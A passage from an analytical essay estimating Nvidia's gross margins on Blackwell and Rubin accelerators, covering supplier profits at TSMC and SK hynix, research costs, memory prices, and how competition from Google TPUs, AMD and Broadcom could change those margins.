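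Epoch AI notes that most Blackwell revenue comes from larger assemblies, such as compute trays that hold several accelerators, and expects these to carry lower percentage margins than the chip alone. Nvidia buys some of the parts in these assemblies and probably earns a lower margin on them than on the chips it designs.

At Morgan Stanley's prices, the two GPUs and one CPU in a Rubin superchip sell for $115,000. The $5,000 price for the CPU cannot include its memory, which costs Nvidia $19,355 in the superchip estimate given earlier. If Nvidia passes this memory on at cost, the superchip sells for about $134,400 and costs $38,902, a gross margin of 71%, compared with at least 83% for a GPU alone at the same prices. Nvidia's decision to halve the CPU memory would then raise the superchip's margin to 77% without increasing its profit. Nvidia probably charges more than cost for the memory, in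 which case both superchip margins are too low.

Networking's effect is harder to judge because Nvidia does not publish a margin for it. Networking made up 16% of data center revenue in the October 2025 quarter. Cables and optical parts bought from other firms probably earn lower margins than accelerators, while switch chips that Nvidia designs itself could earn about the same.

Inventory charges reduce gross margin much more in some quarters than in others. A $4.5 billion charge, the size of the one for the H20, would have cut gross margin by nearly eight percentage points at the revenue of the October 2025 quarter, but by less than four at the revenue of the same quarter a year later.

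Even without exact figures for each of these, it is possible to work out how profitable everything else would have to be. Let *s* be the accelerators' share of Nvidia's revenue and *r* the gross margin on everything else. If accelerators earn 82%, then

0.748 = 0.82*s* + *r*(1 − *s*).

| Accelerators' share of revenue | Margin needed on everything else |
|---|---|
| 50% | 68% |
| 60% | 64% |
| 70% | 58% |
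| 80% | 46% |

All of these are believable margins for boards, racks, networking and gaming products, so the accounts are consistent with an 82% margin on the chip, though they would also fit 79% or 84%. The accounts are more useful for setting a minimum, because if the other products have lower margins on average than accelerators, the accelerator margin must be above 74.8%.

### Adding the cost of research

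All these figures leave out the cost of research because they count only manufacturing. Thousands of engineers spent years developing the B200, and selling it at manufacturing cost would never recover that expense. Some of the 82% therefore pays for past development, though these figures don't show how much.

Huang's $10 billion figure for developing Blackwell is imprecise. Williams applied it to Blackwell specifically, while Tom's Hardware reported it as more than $10 billion spent on Nvidia's "modern GPU architectures and designs", which may cover more than one generation. Nvidia does not break down its research spending by chip, so outsiders cannot confirm either version. The amount is plausible, since at the rate of the October 2025 quarter, Nvidia spends more than that on research, sales and administration in two quarters.

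Including the development cost of $2,000 to $2,200 per module calculated earlier raises the cost of a B200 to between $8,400 and $8,600 and lowers the margin at a price of $35,000 from 82% to about 75% or 76%. If development cost twice as much, the margin would still be about 70%. Development would use up the whole gross profit only if it had cost about $130 billion to $140 billion for Blackwell.

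A fairer version of the objection also accounts for delay and risk, since Nvidia pays its engineers long before it sells the chip and some designs fail. If the $10 billion was tied up for two years and investors required 15% a year, Nvidia would have to recover $13.2 billion. If only one such project in two succeeded, the successful one would have to pay for both, or $26.5 billion. That is $5,300 to $5,900 per module. Even these assumptions, which are deliberately harsh for a company with Nvidia's record, leave a margin of about 65%, or about $23,000 of profit on each B200.

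The calculation for Blackwell alone also omits work that supports every generation, above all the software that customers use to program Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's total operating expenses, which include this work, were $9.2 billion in the October 2026 quarter, or 7.9% of revenue and 10.6% of gross profit. At the same 7.9% of revenue, overhead on a B200 would be about $2,800 and its operating margin would be 74%. This is close to the result from Blackwell's development cost, even though operating expenses also include sales, administration and research on products unrelated to accelerators.

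Rapid growth makes Nvidia's research spending look small relative to revenue, because each quarter's revenue comes from chips Nvidia developed when it was smaller, while the quarter's expenses pay for future chips. The effect is limited, however. If revenue fell back to the $57 billion of the quarter ending in October 2025 while expenses stayed at $9.2 billion and the gross margin at 74.8%, the operating margin would still be 59%.

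Research therefore accounts for perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 of the $28,600 gross profit on a B200, or up to about $6,000 with a generous allowance for risk. The objection is much stronger for a designer with fewer sales. A $10 billion program spread over 500,000 modules costs $20,000 per module, three times the manufacturing cost of a B200.

### AMD, Broadcom and Marvell

Other designers report gross margins that are lower than Nvidia's or about the same, depending on whether the figures follow GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, or are adjusted (non-GAAP). Adjusted figures leave out items such as employees' pay in shares and the gradual write-down of technology acquired by buying other companies.

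| Designer | Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin, GAAP | Gross margin, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Ending October 25, 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| Broadcom | Ending August 2, 2026 | $29.6 billion | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| AMD | Third quarter of 2026 | $13.4 billion | 54% | 56% |
| Marvell | Second quarter of fiscal 2027 | $2.7 billion | 53.1% | 58.9% |

The figures for Broadcom come from its quarterly release (Broadcom, 2026), and those for Marvell come from Marvell. *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) gives AMD's results. Both of AMD's percentages were unchanged from the previous quarter (AMD, 2026).

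The adjustments barely change Nvidia's gross margin but add six percentage points to Broadcom's, nearly all from $1.5 billion of write-downs on acquired technology. These write-downs don't affect the cost of making another chip, so the adjusted gross margin better measures the gap between price and manufacturing cost. Using it also treats the two companies alike, because Nvidia deducts the cost of its own research only after gross profit.

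Operating margins, by contrast, are better compared under GAAP. Broadcom's adjusted operating margin is 68%, slightly above Nvidia's 67%, but it excludes the almost half of research expense that Broadcom pays in shares, which is a real cost to its owners. Under GAAP, Broadcom's operating margin is 54%.

Even the adjusted gross margin includes software as well as chips. Software brings in 30% of Broadcom's revenue and costs very little to copy. If its gross margin was 90%, the gross margin on Broadcom's chips was about 69%. Between the quarters that ended in May and August 2026, Broadcom's revenue rose by $7.4 billion and its adjusted gross profit by $5.1 billion, which is also a margin of about 69% on the additional sales. Most of those sales were AI chips. Huang's figure of 65% for custom chips was therefore probably close, though Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking chips as well as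 accelerators.

Broadcom's adjusted gross margin also fell, from 78% in the August 2025 quarter to 75% a year later, as accelerators became a larger part of its business. Accelerators earn a lower gross margin than its other products. Its adjusted operating margin rose from 66% to 68% over the same year because operating expenses barely grew while revenue nearly doubled. On its earnings call, summarized in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, the company said it expected custom accelerators and rising memory costs to put more pressure on gross margin, but expected operating margin to remain stable.

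Memory shows why a design partner's percentage can be misleading. Take a hypothetical custom chip with $3,000 of HBM and $2,000 of other parts. The partner adds 20% to the cost of the memory and earns a 75% gross margin on the rest:

| | Partner buys the memory | Customer buys the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Price charged by the partner | $11,600 | $8,000 |
| Partner's manufacturing cost | $5,000 | $2,000 |
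| Partner's gross profit | $6,600 | $6,000 |
| Partner's gross margin | 57% | 75% |

When the customer takes over buying the memory, the partner's margin rises by 18 points but its profit falls by $600. If Google starts buying all the HBM for its TPUs, Broadcom's reported gross margin could rise while its profit on each chip falls.

Nvidia's gross margin would also rise, from 82% to 89%, if customers supplied the B200's $2,880 of HBM and Nvidia cut the price by the same amount, keeping its profit at $28,600. A partner that does not buy the memory should therefore be compared with Nvidia at 89%. This supports MBI Deep Dives' objection to Huang's comparison of 70% with 65%.

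AMD's business is closer to Nvidia's, since it designs the whole accelerator, buys the parts and sells the finished product. But its 54% gross margin also covers PC processors and gaming chips, and it does not publish one for accelerators alone. The nearest figure is the operating margin of its data center business, which was about 34%, up from 25% a year earlier. That business also sells Epyc server processors, and strong demand for them accounts for some of the improvement.

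The 34% margin makes AMD look more profitable relative to Nvidia, at 67%, than it is. AMD's data center business alone earned $2.88 billion, more than the $2.83 billion that the whole company earned under GAAP, so AMD must leave some costs out of the results for each business, probably stock-based pay and write-downs on acquisitions. The company's overall GAAP operating margin was 21%.

AMD's lower gross margin explains less than half of the difference in operating margin. The rest comes from operating expenses, which take 33% of AMD's revenue and only 8% of Nvidia's. AMD's operating expenses were about $4.4 billion, nearly half of Nvidia's, while its revenue was less than an eighth of Nvidia's. A designer has to pay to develop a competitive chip and its software before it sells anything, and AMD spreads that cost over far fewer sales.

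Bought-in parts may put the same pressure on AMD's gross margin as on Nvidia's. AMD's first Helios systems, complete racks that combine MI450 accelerators with Epyc processors, are already running customers' workloads. If AMD earns a lower margin on the rest of the rack than on the chips, its overall gross margin could fall even as its profit per accelerator rises.

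## The profit inside the manufacturing cost

The roughly $6,400 that Nvidia pays for a B200 is revenue for its suppliers, which also charge more than their costs. TSMC's gross margin was 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* (2026), an article in the chip industry newsletter Culpium. At that margin, about $62 of every $100 that Nvidia spends at TSMC is gross profit, and the other $38 covers production costs.

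Resource cost is the manufacturing cost minus the fabricators' gross profit. It covers the wages, materials, electricity and wear on machines that go into one more working module. When TSMC raises its wafer price, Nvidia's manufacturing cost goes up but the resource cost does not, because the factory is doing the same work. The joint surplus is the price a buyer pays minus the resource cost, and Nvidia and its fabricators divide it among themselves.

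Margins along the chain multiply. Write *d* for the designer's gross margin and *f* for the average gross margin of its suppliers. Then

resource cost / price = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*).

With *d* at 82% and *f* at 54% (estimated below), resource cost is 0.18 × 0.46, or about 8% of the price. A single company that designed the B200 and made all its parts would report a gross margin of about 92%.

### The resource cost of a B200

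Calculating resource cost from manufacturing cost requires a gross margin for each group of suppliers. Of the $6,306 calculated earlier from Epoch AI's figures, TSMC receives $2,206 for dies and packaging and the memory makers receive $3,600, including payment for dies and memory lost in packaging. Fabricators earn their margin on those lost parts too if Nvidia bears the loss, as Epoch AI assumes.

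In the third quarter of 2026, the memory maker SK hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won, up 328% from a year earlier, and an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won, up 632% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). These growth rates imply that a year earlier it had an operating profit of about 11.4 trillion won on revenue of 24.4 trillion, an operating margin of 47%. Assuming research, sales and administration took another 10% of revenue, its gross margin in late 2025 was about 57%.

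| Supplier | Nvidia pays | Gross margin | Gross profit | Resource cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (dies and packaging) | $2,206 | 62.3% | $1,374 | $832 |
| Memory makers | $3,600 | 57% | $2,052 | $1,548 |
| Board, power parts, final assembly | $500 | Not removed | | $500 |
| Total | $6,306 | 54% | $3,426 | $2,880 |

More than half of what Nvidia counts as the cost of a B200 is therefore gross profit for the memory makers and TSMC. But the fabricators' $3,426 is small next to Nvidia's profit. At a price of $35,000, the joint surplus is $32,120, of which Nvidia receives about 89%, the memory makers 6% and TSMC 4%. Even if the fabricators doubled their profit at Nvidia's expense, Nvidia would still receive 79% of the surplus.

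These are company-wide margins, and the margin on a particular part could be quite different. TSMC's average covers processes ranging from its newest to some more than a decade old. Culpium explains that TSMC normally builds a new factory for each new process and keeps the old ones running. The 4 nm process used for the B200 has been in production for several years, so TSMC has probably written off much of the equipment, and its margin on those wafers may be above the company average. Its margin on packaging may well be below that average.

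The error could be larger for memory, because SK hynix sells ordinary memory as well as HBM, and HBM probably had the higher margin in 2025. The table shows the resource cost of a B200 for a wide range of margins.

| | HBM margin of 47% | HBM margin of 57% | HBM margin of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC margin of 55% | $3,400 | $3,040 | $2,570 |
| TSMC margin of 62.3% | $3,240 | $2,880 | $2,410 |
| TSMC margin of 70% | $3,070 | $2,710 | $2,240 |

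The resource cost is uncertain by about $600 in either direction, but Nvidia's share of the surplus stays between 88% and 91% across that range. The selling price matters about as much, since at $30,000 Nvidia's share would be 87%.

The fabricators also have to pay for research out of their gross profit. Counting research and administration as costs, and so subtracting only operating profit, gives about $3,400. Both figures still include ASML's profit.

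### What the fabricators earned in late 2026

The B200 estimate describes 2025, and fabricators' margins have risen a great deal since then. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion, a gross margin of 66.4% and an operating margin of 58.7% (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*). The gross margin fell 1.3 percentage points from the previous quarter because TSMC had begun shipping 2 nm chips in volume, and a new process is expensive to run at first. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) gives the same reason.

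| Third quarter of 2026 | Nvidia | TSMC | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $46.7 billion | $78.8 billion |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 66.4% | Above 80% |
| Operating margin | 67% | 58.7% | 80% |
| Operating profit | $77.5 billion | $27.4 billion | $62.8 billion |

Nvidia's quarter ended in late October, almost four weeks after the other two. SK hynix's revenue is converted from won at the exchange rate Nam uses for the operating profit. The company's gross margin must be at least as high as its operating margin.

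SK hynix earned more than twice as much as TSMC and kept a larger share of its revenue as profit than Nvidia did. Its total costs rose by about 63% over the year, from 13.1 to 21.3 trillion won, while its revenue more than quadrupled. Operating profit made up 90% of the additional revenue. Costs would have risen far more if SK hynix had earned that revenue by selling more memory at the old prices. If its output grew in line with its costs, its average prices rose by about 160%.

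TSMC's gain was much smaller. Its gross margin a year earlier was 59.5%, according to Culpium. If the cost of a wafer stayed the same, raising the margin from 59.5% to 66.4% would require a price increase of about 21%. TSMC could probably have charged more than that.

Samsung and Micron also sell memory in the same shortage and have presumably benefited from the same prices. SK hynix's results are easier to interpret because it makes little besides memory, whereas Samsung also sells phones, televisions and foundry services.

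Much of this profit comes from chips other than accelerators. High-performance computing accounted for 68% of TSMC's revenue in the quarter, but that category includes processors for servers and Apple's Mac computers as well as AI chips. Phones accounted for another 21%.

Most of SK hynix's operating profit must have come from customers other than Nvidia. Nvidia's direct costs for everything it sold in the October quarter were $29.2 billion, including payments to TSMC, and SK hynix's operating profit was more than twice that. Nam reports that growing HBM4 shipments and a sharp increase in server memory sales drove the company's growth in DRAM, the memory that holds data while a computer runs. Storage drives for data centers also sold well. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large cloud companies, and such agreements cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and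 2028.

HBM probably makes up a modest share of SK hynix's revenue. Epoch AI estimated that the four main chip designers spent $31.5 billion on HBM in 2025. Even if that spending tripled in 2026 and all of it went to SK hynix, HBM would account for about 30% of the company's third-quarter revenue. An 80% margin for the company is therefore weak evidence about the margin on HBM, which could be higher or lower.

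### Higher memory prices and Nvidia's margin

Memory makers' gains must come at someone's expense, possibly Nvidia's. In November 2025, Nvidia said that input costs were rising but that it still expected gross margins in the mid-70s (Fortune, 2025). A year later, it forecast a lower gross margin of 71% to 72%, on revenue of $130 billion, for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to the outlook reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

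On the November earnings call, Nvidia's management described that quarter as the low point for the margin and forecast 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a summary and partial transcript of the call, adds that management was confident in its pricing but did not rule out changing it if competition required. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028.

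At the midpoint of the forecast, 71.5%, Nvidia would make about $4.3 billion less gross profit in the quarter than it would at 74.8%. That looks like a transfer from Nvidia to its suppliers, and some of it probably is. But a falling percentage can also result from passing a cost on to customers. Suppose a product sells for $100 and has $25.20 of direct costs, the same proportion as Nvidia's sales in the October quarter:

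- If Nvidia absorbs the whole increase, a 13% rise in its costs brings the margin down to 71.5%, and its profit falls by $3.30.
- If Nvidia raises its price by the same number of dollars as its costs, an 18% rise brings the margin down to 71.5%, and its profit stays at $74.80.

Customers pay the memory makers in the second case, and Nvidia loses nothing. The margin forecast is consistent with both.

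Nvidia's shift toward Rubin also explains some of the decline. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the October quarter, its first in volume. If that rises to $50 billion out of $130 billion in total revenue, and Rubin earns the 71% margin estimated earlier for a superchip with its CPU memory, Nvidia's overall margin would slip to about 74% even if parts prices rose no further. That would account for roughly a third of the expected drop.

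A real transfer of profit to memory makers could be large if the price of HBM4 rises from about $17 per GB to the $53 that Bernstein forecasts for 2027. If the manufacturing cost stays at about $7.30 per GB, which implies a 57% gross margin at $17, the whole $36 increase is extra profit for memory makers. The table applies these figures to a Rubin module, assuming a 90% packaging yield and TSMC's latest gross margin.

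| | HBM4 at $17 | HBM4 at $53, Nvidia absorbs it | HBM4 at $53, buyers pay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the module | $55,000 | $55,000 | $66,500 |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $46,400 | $34,900 | $46,400 |
| Memory makers' gross profit | $3,100 | $14,600 | $14,600 |
| TSMC's gross profit | $1,700 | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| Nvidia's gross margin | 84% | 64% | 70% |
| Nvidia's share of the joint surplus | 91% | 68% | 74% |

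The resource cost is about $3,700 in all three columns. The memory makers' share of the surplus rises from 6% to 28% if Nvidia absorbs the increase, or to 23% if buyers pay it. TSMC gains nothing in either case, although its work is just as necessary as before.

Nvidia would find it very hard to maintain its percentage margin after a cost increase of this size. To keep the margin at 84%, it would have to charge about $129,000 for the module, because at that margin the price must rise by about $6.40 for every extra dollar of cost.

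Bernstein's HBM4 price of $53 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's forecast of a 72% to 73% company-wide margin. Accelerators appear to earn a higher margin than Nvidia's other products, so the module must earn at least that much. At Bernstein's memory price, Nvidia would have to charge about $73,000 or more for the module, a third above Morgan Stanley's $55,000. Either Nvidia is planning a large price increase or it expects to pay much less for memory than Bernstein thinks. Its customers may be able to afford an increase, as Nvidia says the rental price of a B300 has risen by more than 60% since launch.

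Long contracts could be keeping Nvidia's memory costs down in the meantime. Nvidia's supply commitments were $50.3 billion in November 2025, according to the finance chief's commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, and $119 billion by the following April. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, reports a further rise from $279 billion to $390 billion, and 东方财富网's account of the earnings call also gives the $390 billion figure. Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors that the company's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

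At the October quarter's rate, the $390 billion in commitments would cover Nvidia's direct costs for more than three years. But Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028. If fiscal 2027 revenue is about $420 billion, direct costs the next year would be around $200 billion, and the commitments would cover about two years. Some of the increase in commitments may come from the higher price of memory rather than larger orders. The total also does not show how much Nvidia has promised to memory makers and how much to TSMC, or whether the contracts fix prices. If they fix only quantities, they protect Nvidia from shortages but not from expensive memory.

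### Why a foundry needs a high gross margin

TSMC needs far more buildings and machines to earn its 66.4% margin than Nvidia needs to earn its 74.8%. Culpium puts TSMC's 2024 capital intensity, its spending on property and equipment as a share of revenue, at over 33%, and Nvidia's at 2.5%. Depreciation, the annual charge for wear on those assets, made up 45% of TSMC's production costs and 5.7% of Nvidia's.

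TSMC's spending has grown since. In January 2026 it planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and by October it planned to invest up to $64 billion. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so reaching $64 billion would take $23.4 billion in the last quarter, compared with $13.8 billion in the third. 张 reports that TSMC is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, when four or five is normal. On average, analysts expect it to invest $75 billion in 2027, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS expects $90 billion.

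Depreciation covers the wear on the factories but not a return for the investors whose money is tied up in them. Gross profit has to provide that return and also pay for research and administration. So the lowest gross margin that keeps investors willing to supply capital is roughly

required gross margin = *o* + *rk*,

where *o* is operating expenses as a share of revenue, *r* is the annual return that investors require before tax, and *k* is the capital tied up for each dollar of annual revenue.

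If TSMC invests a third of its revenue every year and writes the assets off over five years, the equipment in use is worth about one year's revenue. Factories also take two to three years to build, which ties up more money before they produce anything, so we assume that *k*, the ratio of capital to annual revenue, is 1.3. A 15% return on that capital requires 19.5% of revenue. Adding operating expenses, which are 7.8% of revenue, gives a required gross margin of about 27%.

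Nvidia's operating expenses are almost the same share of revenue, 7.9%, but its *k* is only about 0.16, even including inventory, so it needs a gross margin of about 10%. The 17-point difference is the part of a foundry's margin that pays for its factories.

TSMC's operating margin of 58.7% is much higher than 27%. Even if investors required a 20% annual return and TSMC tied up two dollars of capital for each dollar of revenue, it would need a margin of only 48%. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC had NT$477 billion left after paying for its new plants, or about 32% of its revenue. That share is well below its operating margin but still very high for a company in the middle of a record expansion.

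The case for a higher margin depends on the risk that customers will stop ordering and leave TSMC with idle factories. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, told investors in January 2026, "I am also very nervous," and warned that careless expansion would be a disaster for the company. But at its current margin, TSMC could absorb a large drop in revenue. If revenue fell by 30% and production costs didn't fall at all, its gross margin would still be 52%.

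Culpium argues that Nvidia faces much less risk, because the worst that can happen to it is being stuck with unsold inventory. The newsletter says Nvidia could have written off its entire inventory at the end of October 2025 and kept a gross margin close to TSMC's. Charging that $19.8 billion of inventory against that quarter alone would have cut Nvidia's gross margin from 73.4% to 39%, so the claim is wrong for the quarter. It holds over four such quarters, for which the margin would have been 65%.

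Nvidia's commitments have since made the argument much weaker. Its $390 billion of obligations to suppliers equal about five quarters of operating profit at the October 2026 rate. To the extent that Nvidia cannot cancel them, it carries some of the risk that TSMC and the memory makers would otherwise bear, so those firms need less margin to compensate for risk.

Memory makers have a stronger claim to high margins in good years because their bad years can be very bad. SK hynix made an operating loss in 2023. But it now expects the shortage to last through 2030, and it plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than its operating profit for the third quarter. It evidently doesn't need all of its current profit to pay for new factories.

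The same formula can separate an ordinary return from rent, which is income beyond what a firm needs to keep supplying and investing. For the B200 in 2025, assuming the memory makers need as much capital as TSMC, about $1,800 of the fabricators' $3,426 gross profit is rent, compared with about $25,000 of Nvidia's $28,700. Allowing for the cost of factories therefore raises Nvidia's share, from 89% of the joint surplus to about 93% of the rent.

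## How rival chip designs would change the margin

Nvidia's gross profit of about $28,600 on a B200 has three parts. Some of it repays the research needed to create the chip. Some comes from market power, because Nvidia can keep its price above cost as long as buyers see no other chip as equally good. The rest comes from scarcity. When the factories are full, the price rises until demand matches supply, and this would happen even if ten designers shared the output.

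A rival with an equally good chip removes Nvidia's market power. Chips remain scarce, however, if the rival uses the same TSMC production lines and the same three memory makers, because each chip made for the rival leaves one fewer for Nvidia to sell. Competition can also push prices too low to cover research costs, but only for a while, because designers that lose money drop out and prices recover.

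On the earlier estimates, research accounts for $2,000 to $6,000 per module, so market power and scarcity together account for at least $22,000. Price and cost alone do not show how that amount divides between the two, but scarcity is probably a large part of the margin at present. A seller that relies on market power keeps output low to keep its price up, whereas Nvidia has committed $390 billion to obtaining more parts.

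### From one seller to four

The economist Abba Lerner measured market power as the gap between the price and the cost of one more unit, as a share of the price:

*L* = (*P* − *c*) / *P*.

For an accelerator, this Lerner index equals the gross margin over manufacturing cost. How far it falls when rivals enter depends on how the firms compete. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, each firm decides how many units to make, taking the other firms' output as given, and the price settles at the level where buyers purchase every unit.

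One more chip earns a firm *P* − *c*, but it also lowers the price of every other chip the firm sells. The firm stops expanding when the two effects cancel. If it makes *q* of the *Q* chips on the market, and each extra chip lowers the price by *b*, that point is

*P* − *c* = *bq*.

The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Here it equals *P*/(*bQ*). Dividing both sides of the equation by *P* then gives

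(*P* − *c*) / *P* = (*q*/*Q*) / ε.

A firm's margin is its market share divided by the elasticity, ε. With *n* equal firms, each has a share of 1/*n* and a margin of 1/(*n*ε). The table shows the margins for a chip that costs $6,400 to make, with an elasticity of 1.25.

| Sellers | Gross margin | Price | Chips sold, relative to one seller | Gross profit of each seller, relative to one seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
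| 1 | 80% | $32,000 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | $10,700 | 3.9 | 33% |
| 3 | 27% | $8,700 | 5.1 | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | $8,000 | 5.7 | 9% |

The second seller has by far the largest effect, cutting the price by two-thirds. Total spending on chips still rises by about a third, because customers buy almost four times as many.

Research costs limit how far competition can lower the price. If one company sold all of the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell modules that Epoch AI assumes, it would earn a gross profit of $115 billion to $128 billion at these prices. With four sellers, each would earn $10 billion to $11 billion, about what Huang said Blackwell cost to develop. With five, each would earn less than that. In this model the market supports about four designers, and the price stays above $6,400.

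The model's least realistic assumption is unlimited manufacturing capacity. Going from one seller to two would require fabricators to make nearly four times as many chips at the same cost per chip, when they cannot fill their existing orders. If they cannot make more, a second designer would take a share of the existing supply but hardly affect the price. The model also assumes that the chips are interchangeable and that firms compete by choosing quantities. If two firms with equal chips and idle capacity competed on price instead, they would undercut each other until both charged $6,400.

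The elasticity of 1.25 is an assumption too, chosen because it makes a single seller's margin close to Nvidia's. It is probably too high for the short run. Accelerator buyers also need buildings, power and networking. If chips make up 44% of a data center's cost, a 1% increase in chip prices raises the total cost by only 0.44%. For chip sales to fall by 1.25% as a result, demand for data centers would have to fall by about 2.8% for every 1% increase in their cost.

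Nvidia already has rivals. If it had 70% of the market and the elasticity were 1.25, the formula would give it a margin of 56%, well below the estimated 82%. A margin of 82% would require an elasticity of about 0.85, unless buyers see the rival chips as inferior or a shortage is holding up the price.

### Google's TPUs

Google comes closest to being the second seller in the model. For years it used its TPUs itself or rented them out through its cloud. According to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026), it now also sells them as hardware, though it still keeps most of them.

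The AI developer Anthropic agreed in 2025 to buy or rent about a million TPU v7 chips. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) estimates that Broadcom is selling 400,000 of them in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip including its share of the rack. The equivalent figure for Nvidia's GB300 rack is about $55,600 per accelerator. Anthropic rents the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion, at an estimated $1.60 per chip per hour, which is consistent with a five-year contract.

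The same analysts compare the total cost of ownership, which spreads the purchase price, power and other running costs over the chip's life. A TPU v7 costs Google about 44% less per hour than a chip in Nvidia's GB200 system, and an outside customer pays up to 30% less. If the GB200 costs $100, Google's cost is $56 and a customer with the full discount pays $70, so Google keeps about 20% of the rent. Google undercuts Nvidia but still makes a profit, which is closer to Cournot's model than to a price war.

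Hourly cost alone is not enough to compare the chips, because they do different amounts of work in an hour. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, ran the same open model, Qwen3.5 397B, on both companies' chips. They divided the hourly cost by the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At 100 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU v7, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300.

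To match the TPU in this test, Nvidia would have to make a B200 about 18% cheaper to own and run. If Nvidia's price accounts for 44% of the total cost, that price would have to fall by 42%, which would lower a 75% gross margin to about 57%. Equal competition from Google alone could therefore be expensive for Nvidia.

However, the test used 8-bit numbers, a format that suits the TPU v7. Nvidia's chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, with some loss of accuracy, and they still lead in that format. Nvidia's GB300 racks also do better when one group of chips processes the prompt and another generates the answer. Ibarra and colleagues found that the GB300 did about 30% more work per dollar in that arrangement at middling response times, though Google's software for outside customers did not yet fully support it. A customer choosing among the newest systems may therefore save nothing by using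 a TPU.

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, claims larger gains, with 2.7 times the performance per dollar in training and 80% more in running finished models. *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026) reports these figures and a Morgan Stanley forecast of $84 billion in direct TPU sales in 2027. Nvidia's growth forecast implies revenue of roughly $735 billion in its next fiscal year. On those figures, Google's direct TPU sales would be about a ninth of Nvidia's revenue, though the chips that Google uses itself or rents out also replace Nvidia chips.

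### Amazon, AMD and Broadcom

There is less evidence on Amazon's Trainium. Kurian says that Google's TPU business is more than twice the size of the next-largest cloud company's. In the podcast interview that MBI Deep Dives discusses, Huang challenged Amazon to demonstrate the 40% advantage it claims for Trainium. If Amazon means 40% more work per dollar, the same work costs 29% less, and Nvidia would have to cut its gross margin to about 29% to match it. Nvidia doubled its data center sales without any such cut, so either the claim doesn't hold for most customers' work or Amazon could not supply enough chips to test it.

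Bernstein has better price estimates for AMD and Broadcom. 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026) summarizes Bernstein's comparison of five systems, including Jalapeno, a chip OpenAI designed for its own use. The last column is the cost of a whole data center that draws one gigawatt.

| System | Price per accelerator, without HBM | Accelerators | Cost of the system | Cost of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Almost $30,000 | 72 | $4.13 million | $36.5 billion |
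| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | $55,000 | 72 | $7.52 million | $39.5 billion |
| AMD Helios | $35,000 | 72 | $7.33 million | $35.7 billion |
| Google TPU v7 | $22,000 | 64 | $2.69 million | $39.0 billion |
| OpenAI Jalapeno | $16,000 | 128 | $5.03 million | $34.6 billion |

In June, Bernstein estimated the Rubin rack at $9.1 million. The bank has since cut its assumed price for HBM4 from $48 to $30.60 per GB. (The $53 used earlier appears to be the $48 plus the 10% that Bernstein expects Nvidia to add.) At $30.60, a Rubin module would cost Nvidia about $13,000 to $14,300 to make. Bernstein also adds the price of the memory to the $55,000, which brings the module's price to about $64,700 and Nvidia's margin to 78–80%.

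AMD charges $20,000 less than Nvidia for each accelerator, which saves the buyer $1.44 million on a rack of 72, but the whole rack is only $190,000 cheaper. AMD includes 50% more HBM than Nvidia, plus more ordinary memory and networking, and buyers pay shortage prices for the memory. Most of what buyers save on AMD's lower margin therefore goes to other suppliers, though buyers get more memory in return. Bernstein may overstate AMD's costs somewhat because it assumes the largest possible amount of storage.

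AMD has also paid for customers with its own shares. Its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI included a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares as it deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. For every $100 of share price, the full warrant is worth $16 billion, or about $2.7 billion per gigawatt, which amounts to a rebate of about 12% on the $23 billion that a gigawatt of Helios racks costs in Bernstein's model. US accounting rules treat shares given to a customer as a reduction in revenue, so the warrant should lower AMD's reported gross margin as OpenAI takes delivery.

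Broadcom competes with Nvidia through its customers' designs, including the TPU and OpenAI's chip. Bernstein assumes a margin of about 55% for Broadcom and 70% for Nvidia. At those margins, Broadcom's price would be a third lower than Nvidia's for a chip with the same manufacturing cost.

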